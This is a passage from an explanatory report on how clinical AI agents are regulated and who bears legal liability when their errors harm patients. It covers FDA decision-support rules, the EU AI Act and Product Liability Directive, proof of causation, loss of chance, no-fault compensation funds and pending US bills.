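The same numbers are much less reassuring for Doctronic. Under the original rule, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would have averaged about 1.3 per drug, so experience with vitamins could have led to looser review of blood thinners. The state has since corrected this by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, as well as the office's approval, before renewals in that group can skip advance review. But Pavelle says many patients come back for more, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

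Even 250 separate patients would be too few to detect added harm from the drugs with the most serious risks. Suppose 2% of people on a blood thinner have a serious bleed each year under perfect prescribing, and the agent's mistakes raise this to 3%. Among 250 patients followed for 90 days, the expected number of bleeds would rise from 1.2 to 1.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By the sample size formula for trials, detecting it would require following two groups of about 3,800 patients each for a year. The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement are mostly measures such as approval rates, agreement with physicians and patient satisfaction, so the agent could do well on all of them while the extra bleeds went unnoticed.

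## Who answers in law for harm to a patient

If an agent's mistakes cause extra bleeds that no pilot detects, the patients still need care and may want compensation. Regulators decide whether a developer needs permission before selling an agent, and courts decide after an injury who must pay. A developer can face a lawsuit over software that needed no permission, and federal approval blocks only some claims.

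### Which software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that shows how the agency reads the exemption but does not bind anyone, lists four conditions. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all of them:

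- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors and gene sequencers.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results, clinical notes and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

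Small differences between agents can therefore change their legal status. An agent that reads symptom codes and gives a doctor a list of possible rare diseases could be exempt. If it also analyses a table of the patient's gene variants, it is a device, because the FDA treats the variants as a pattern from a sequencer. Gene data greatly improved DeepRare's accuracy, so in the United States the more accurate version of such a tool would face more regulation.

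The chest-pain agent would be a device even if it only gave advice. The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses reported heart tracings and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks, because the decision is urgent and a doctor has little time to review the reasoning. Sepsis alerts are devices for the same reason. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

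### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than several did not qualify for the exemption from the device rules. Critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways From FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). On 6 January 2026, the FDA announced that it would not enforce those rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for the exemption.

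A program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier prescriptions without FDA review. It may also estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease without review, but a program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours still needs it. The law firm Cooley calls these changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which is accurate for most urgent uses.

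The change matters more for rare diseases that develop slowly. Software may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but an improbable disease can still matter. For example, a child with seizures probably doesn't have a POLG mutation, but valproate could kill a child who does. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and is most likely to be wrong about diseases it has hardly seen.

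The FDA also recommends that software alert the doctor when expected information is missing. This would help with a missing laboratory result, but an agent whose search cannot read scanned letters has nothing to indicate that a letter should be there.

### Agents that act

An agent that places an order itself is not making a recommendation to a professional, so that function falls outside the exemption. Other functions of the same agent, such as booking appointments, may not be medical devices. State waivers like those Utah grants do not change federal device law.

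The FDA has not written separate rules for agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI that ranks risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting alone, and by the consequences of a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also asked whether agents need extra scrutiny because they take several steps, use outside tools and give humans fewer chances to intervene.

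The FDA asked whether more uncertainty before a product goes on sale might be acceptable if the developer monitors it closely afterwards, a question central to the dispute over *monitored release*. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the ideas for controls after release may require new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so developers cannot rely on it.

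The FDA received more than 500 comments on generative AI medical devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported ranking risk by autonomy and consequences. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance. As of the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA did not seem to have authorized any device based on generative AI.

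### Europe's postponed duties

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment must meet medical device law, and an outside body usually checks it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but as of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply to medical systems.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws cover, according to a European Parliament summary. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* places medical devices in the later group. The European Commission may also limit the AI Act's requirements where device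 law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

### One patient and three possible defendants

Suppose the 72-year-old with the torn aorta survives with permanent brain damage. The agent's search missed the cardiologist's letter, and it drafted an order for a blood thinner, which a doctor approved within half a minute. The patient can sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer, but not the agent, because it is not a legal person and has no money.

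To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says that health care providers in most US states are liable if something goes wrong while they use an AI tool. He also describes a standoff between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them.

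Courts have given little guidance. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University reported finding only 51 US decisions about physical injuries involving software. Lawyers in a case about an agent will have to argue largely from older cases about drugs, devices and simpler programs.

### The doctor

A court would compare the doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field and circumstances. The fact that an agent proposed the order is no defence if such a doctor would have refused it. Here, a competent doctor might have compared the pulses in both arms and requested a scan before giving a blood thinner. If no doctor could have found the letter, this doctor was not negligent in missing it, but may have been negligent in not examining the patient.

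Overruling an agent can also be risky. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not offer similar protection, even though the doctor gave standard care in that case too.

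In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share was about 73% when an AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist disagreed, and 50% when the AI had also missed it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research in which doctors who disagreed with AI were at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

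Jurors see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements between doctors and AI. If an AI raises 100 alarms and 90 are false, a doctor who dismisses them all is right 90 times, but only the ten patients whose disease was missed have a reason to sue. Telling the mock jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case.

The people in these experiments read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, and most real malpractice claims end without a jury verdict. But if doctors believe that overruling an agent is legally dangerous, they will approve more of its mistakes, whether or not they would lose in court. That would weaken the review that *clinician decides* relies on.

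### The hospital

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, and it also has duties of its own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital must use reasonable care in maintaining safe equipment, choosing competent doctors, overseeing patient care and enforcing adequate safety rules. These duties would cover both selecting and supervising an agent. A lawyer for the patient with the torn aorta would ask whether the hospital had checked if the agent could read scanned letters, whether staff had reported similar failures, and how many orders each doctor had to review in an hour.

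A hospital that tests how well its doctors check an AI agent's work can create evidence against itself. If it plants errors in draft orders and finds that its doctors catch only 60% of them, a patient's lawyer could use that result to argue that the hospital knew its review was weak. US law reduces this risk by keeping some patient safety records out of lawsuits. A hospital that measured nothing could still be negligent for failing to supervise, but the patient would have a harder time proving it.

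Hospitals argue that developers should do more to evaluate AI products after release. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks for standards under which vendors and developers would do this, and MedTech Dive reports that many hospitals lack the resources to do it themselves. That is a fair objection to making a small hospital retest a complex model, but it is less convincing for failures that only the hospital can see, such as an agent that cannot open the hospital's archive.

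Contracts can change who pays without changing who was at fault. A vendor may require a hospital to indemnify it, which means the hospital covers the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the American Medical Association's October 2026 liability framework targets these clauses.

### The developer

Product liability law lets patients sue the manufacturer of a defective product, sometimes without proving that the manufacturer was careless. US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In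 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot's design proceed. A faulty order drafted by an agent seems closer to a software malfunction than to the ideas in a book, though a developer would argue that the order is only information.

If the agent is a product, the patient could argue that its design was defective. In many states this means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. One alternative would be an agent that does not draft an order for a blood thinner until it has considered whether the patient has a tear in the aorta. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a similar claim about hospital software. The suit alleged that an ordering system's confusing design had turned a doctor's request for continuous oxygen monitoring into an occasional check, after which the patient suffered brain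 damage.

The patient could also claim that the developer failed to warn about a known danger, such as the agent's inability to read scanned documents. For drugs and many devices, the learned intermediary rule lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. An adequate warning to the doctor would therefore defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but not a claim that the design was defective. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's supreme court held that the maker of a surgical robot also had to warn the hospital that bought it.

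The learned intermediary rule makes little sense for an agent that prescribes without a doctor. A court might then require the developer to warn patients directly, but a warning is useful only if the patient can act on it. An accurate warning that the agent may miss rare diseases would be of little help to a patient who doesn't know they have one.

### When federal approval blocks a claim

Federal law sometimes bars state-law claims against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a patient could not use state law to challenge the design or labelling of a heart catheter that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

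Most AI devices went through a less demanding process, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In that process, the maker must show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that this kind of clearance generally does not block claims under state law. Software that the FDA doesn't review has even less protection. The FDA relaxed its requirements in January 2026, which made some products easier to sell but did not protect their developers from lawsuits.

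### When one injury in three is the agent's fault

The patient with the torn aorta has a fairly clear case on causation, because the blood thinner was the wrong drug and a scan would have found the tear. Many patients won't be able to show that an agent's mistake caused their harm. In the earlier example, an agent's mistakes raise the risk of a serious bleed on a blood thinner from 2% to 3%, so 30 of 1,000 patients bleed instead of 20. The mistakes cause ten of the 30 bleeds, but no one can tell from the records which ten.

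Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50%. If *R* is the risk with the agent divided by the risk without it, and the agent prevents no bleeds in other patients, the probability that it caused a particular bleed is

(*R* − 1) / *R*

Here *R* is 1.5, and the probability that the agent caused any given patient's injury is one in three. All 30 patients lose their claims, and the developer pays nothing for the ten injuries its agent caused.

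| Risk rises from 2% to | Bleeds per 1,000 patients | Caused by the agent | Probability for each patient | Who can prove causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 10 | 33% | Nobody |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 50% | Nobody |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 60% | All 50 |

The rule undercompensates patients when the agent adds a small risk and overcompensates them when it adds a large one. In the last row, 50 patients can win although the agent injured only 30. US courts have applied the rule's reasoning to drugs. When the *Daubert* case over the morning sickness drug Bendectin returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges looked for evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

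The formula gives too low a figure if the agent also prevents some bleeds. If it prevents five of the original 20 and causes 15 others, the total is still 30, but it caused half of them. Evidence about an individual patient can also change the probability. If the agent's logs show that it ignored a recent bleeding ulcer when it recommended the drug, that patient's case is much stronger than average, so preserving the logs matters as much for compensation as for safety. The original 2% is also difficult to estimate when sicker patients receive different treatment, so the two sides may disagree about *R*.

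### Paying for a lost chance

Some states allow patients to recover for loss of chance, which treats the reduced chance of a good outcome as an injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a delay in diagnosing lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. Washington's supreme court allowed the claim even though the patient would probably have died anyway. A common method of calculating damages multiplies the full value of the loss by the chance lost. Here that chance is 14 percentage points, so a $1 million loss would lead to a payment of $140,000.

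Even when damages are proportional to the lost chance of survival, they are slightly too low if only the families of patients who die bring claims. Of 100 patients affected by the delay, 75 die, 61 of whom would have died without it. The delay therefore caused 14 of the 75 deaths, or about 19%, but each family receives only 14% of the full amount.

The gap is far larger for the blood thinner. The agent reduced each patient's chance of avoiding a bleed from 98% to 97%, so each of the 30 patients who bled would receive 1% of their loss under this method. Together they would receive less than a third of the cost of one bleed, although the agent caused ten. To cover those ten, a court would have to award each injured patient a third of the loss, which matches the probability that the agent caused their bleed. Courts developed loss of chance mainly for patients who were already ill and whose treatment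 was delayed, so it fits an agent that misses a cancer better than one that adds a small risk to a common drug. Some states, including Texas, reject the doctrine altogether.

### Claims that expire before the injury appears

A patient whose injury appears late can run out of time to sue. Many states start the limitation period when the patient discovers the injury or reasonably should have discovered it. But some also set a final deadline, called a statute of repose, that runs from the date of the mistake. For most malpractice claims, this deadline is five years in Georgia and seven in Massachusetts.

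If an agent advises against investigating a patient's bowel symptoms and a doctor finds cancer six years later, the deadline for a claim in Georgia will have passed before the patient knows there is a reason to sue. In Massachusetts, the patient would still have a year. Statistical evidence may arrive even later, since the pattern in the hospital network example took five years to emerge. Legislatures wrote these deadlines for human decisions, to protect doctors from having to defend them after memories have faded and records have gone. That reason is weaker for an agent whose developer can store every input, version and output.

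### When there is no settled standard of care

When a disease has only a few dozen known patients, there may be no usual practice to compare the doctor's decision with. The few available experts may disagree, and some may have developed the treatment in dispute. An agent's recommendation of an unusual drug based on three case reports could be reckless or the best advice available.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a well-known exception to courts' usual reliance on professional custom. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, a disease that affected about 1 in 25,000 people of that age. A patient lost much of her sight before her doctors tested her at 32. Washington's supreme court found them negligent even though they had followed custom, because the test was cheap and harmless and the damage was permanent.

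This resembles the threshold reasoning described earlier, under which a small probability can justify a safe test when the disease is dangerous. Few courts have followed the case, partly because nobody can test every patient for thousands of rare diseases. Agents could strengthen the argument by making it easy to consider them all. If a hospital owned an agent that reliably identified a treatable rare disease, a patient might argue that failing to use it was negligent.

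### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) resolves several of these questions in favour of patients. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an agent already on sale by then generally stays under the older rules. The directive treats software as a product wherever it runs. An injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

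A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release and, if it is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent that harm. A sepsis alert that fails to go off could therefore be defective, which helps patients injured by errors of omission.

More than one company can be liable. If a developer builds an agent on another company's model and a defect in the model causes the injury, the patient may be able to sue both. A hospital that substantially modifies an agent and puts it into service can also count as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a commercial agent on such software remains liable for the agent.

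The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a doctor should have caught the mistake, although national law may let it recover money from others. It also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract. Under the US learned intermediary rule, by contrast, warning the doctor can end a claim over inadequate warnings.

A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices have been delayed until August 2028, so until then patients cannot rely on breaches of those duties, though they can rely on breaches of device law.

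If a patient proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. If the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the court must also presume it, provided the patient shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

It is unclear how courts will apply these presumptions to the 30 patients who bled. Bleeding is typical of a defect that leads to bad prescriptions of blood thinners, so each patient might benefit from a presumption of causation. The developer would reply that two-thirds of the bleeds would have happened anyway. Because the presumptions shift the burden of proof but do not divide damages by probability, no patient would receive anything if the court accepted that reply. If the court rejected it, the developer would pay for all 30 injuries, although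 the defect caused only ten.

Patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone who had no way of learning that the hospital used an agent may therefore have longer. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Someone treated in the product's ninth year could therefore have only about a year to sue over an injury that appears at once. A substantial modification of the agent restarts this ten- or 25-year period, but a minor update doesn't.

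Claims involving the rarest diseases may still fail, because a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless national law removes this defence. But the defence must take account of knowledge that emerges while the developer controls the product, which includes being able to update it. If researchers publish a warning about a drug two years after an agent's release, a developer that can still update the agent cannot rely on what was known at release. It may also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety.

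EU countries must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. National law still governs claims against careless doctors. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on proving fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

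### Whether patients should agree to the agent

Doctors must tell patients about the important risks of a treatment and its alternatives. US consent law has dealt much less with how a doctor arrives at a recommendation. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that it generally does not require doctors to disclose their use of AI. Some states have since added specific disclosure duties. California, for example, requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed provider has reviewed them.

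The case for telling patients about an agent is strongest when it acts alone, because the patient might reasonably have expected a human to decide. It is also strong if the patient has a known rare disease and developers have tested the agent almost entirely on people without that disease. A general notice that "this hospital uses AI" helps neither patient, because they would need to know which decision the agent makes, what evidence supports it for someone like them, and how to see a human instead.

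Disclosure cannot justify careless treatment. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to give up the right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. California's supreme court refused to enforce the agreement, reasoning that someone who needs care has little power to bargain. A patient who can see only an agent because no doctor is available has similarly little power.

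### Blame, and what money can do

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A doctor who approves 200 orders a day can easily become one. If the agent didn't show the letter, and no reasonable examination would have revealed the problem, blaming the doctor would be unfair and would not fix the search. Blame is easier to justify if the doctor had time to examine the patient and chose not to.

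A patient with permanent brain damage may need care for decades, whether or not the doctor or anyone else did something wrong. Deciding who should pay for that care is therefore partly separate from deciding who deserves blame, but negligence law makes compensation depend on finding someone at fault.

Damages can cover carers, equipment and lost wages, but they can't restore a person's sight or memory, so the prospect of damages is a poor reason to accept a preventable permanent injury. Damages can make a developer more careful about the next patient, but only if the likely payments reflect the harm. If most injured patients never learn that an agent was involved, or can't prove that it caused their injury, the expected cost to the developer will be far too low.

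### Strict liability, shared liability and no-fault funds

Suppose each of the 30 bleeds costs the patient $300,000. The agent caused ten of them, or $3 million of harm.

| Rule | Who receives payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nobody | $0 |
| Strict liability with the usual proof of causation | Nobody | $0 |
| Liability in proportion to probability | 30 patients, a third of the loss each | $3 million |
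| No-fault fund that presumes causation | 30 patients, the full loss each | $9 million |

Under strict liability, a patient does not have to prove that the developer was careless. This rule suits AI agents because outsiders can rarely reconstruct the choices that went into a model, and the developer can spread the cost of compensation over all its customers. But it does not help patients who cannot prove that the agent caused their injury, and it could make developers avoid rare diseases, where errors are common and sales are few. Patients with those diseases might then be harmed by having no agent.

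Shared liability divides the cost among those who could have prevented the injury. According to Tanner, the AMA wants responsibility to match each party's ability to understand and reduce a tool's risks. For the patient with the torn aorta, a jury might assign 20% to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the developer. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient receives $1 million if the damages are $2 million and the developer is bankrupt. Where the defendants are jointly liable, the patient can collect the full $2 million from the hospital. Shared liability also encourages each party to spend money proving that the others were at fault.

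A no-fault fund pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries this way since 1974, including injuries from medical treatment, and generally bars lawsuits for the same losses. But a patient there must still show that treatment caused the injury, which the 30 patients who bled could have trouble doing. The US vaccine injury program avoids some of this difficulty by presuming that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. A tax on each dose funds the program.

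A similar fund for clinical agents could list serious bleeds after an agent starts or renews a blood thinner as injuries it compensates. It would pay quickly, but it would also pay the 20 people who would have bled anyway, so it would cost three times as much as compensating only the patients the agent harmed. Errors of omission would be harder to list, because a late cancer diagnosis can follow a reasonable decision. A flat fee per patient would also charge the developer of a dangerous agent no more than the developer of a safe one. The fund could correct this by raising a developer's fee when its patients have more injuries than expected, but it would need the same statistics on delayed harm that hospitals struggle to collect.

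For permanent injuries of uncertain cause, a fund with fees tied to results seems the best of these arrangements, as long as patients can still sue over reckless conduct. For a clear design failure, such as an agent that ignores an allergy in the record, strict liability is simpler and gives the developer a stronger reason to fix it. The EU directive allows for both, since member states may use compensation schemes when no liable company can pay.

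### Proposals in the United States

Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers disclose how the systems work and where they fail. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

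The RISE Act would make sense if disclosure let doctors catch most errors, but the evidence on human review gives little reason to expect that. The Act would also protect developers only when a professional uses the tool, giving them a reason to keep a doctor in the process even if the doctor's review achieved little. The AI LEAD Act would put more pressure on the company that can change the design.

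Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product, the AMA would make that organization responsible for the harmful errors that result.

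This position is in some tension with the AMA's view that doctors should be in charge, partly so that someone is accountable for each decision. The two are compatible if the shield covers only failures a careful doctor could not have noticed. If it also covered a doctor who approved an obviously dangerous order, the patient would lose much of the protection a human decision is supposed to provide.

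The insurance requirement would help patients whatever happens to the shield, because a patient who wins a judgment against a start-up with no money would collect little. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's renewal pilot, has already bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. An insurer that must pay for injuries also has a reason to demand data on them before setting a price. But neither insurance nor the two bills would help the 30 patients who bled much, because each patient would still have to prove that the agent caused the injury.
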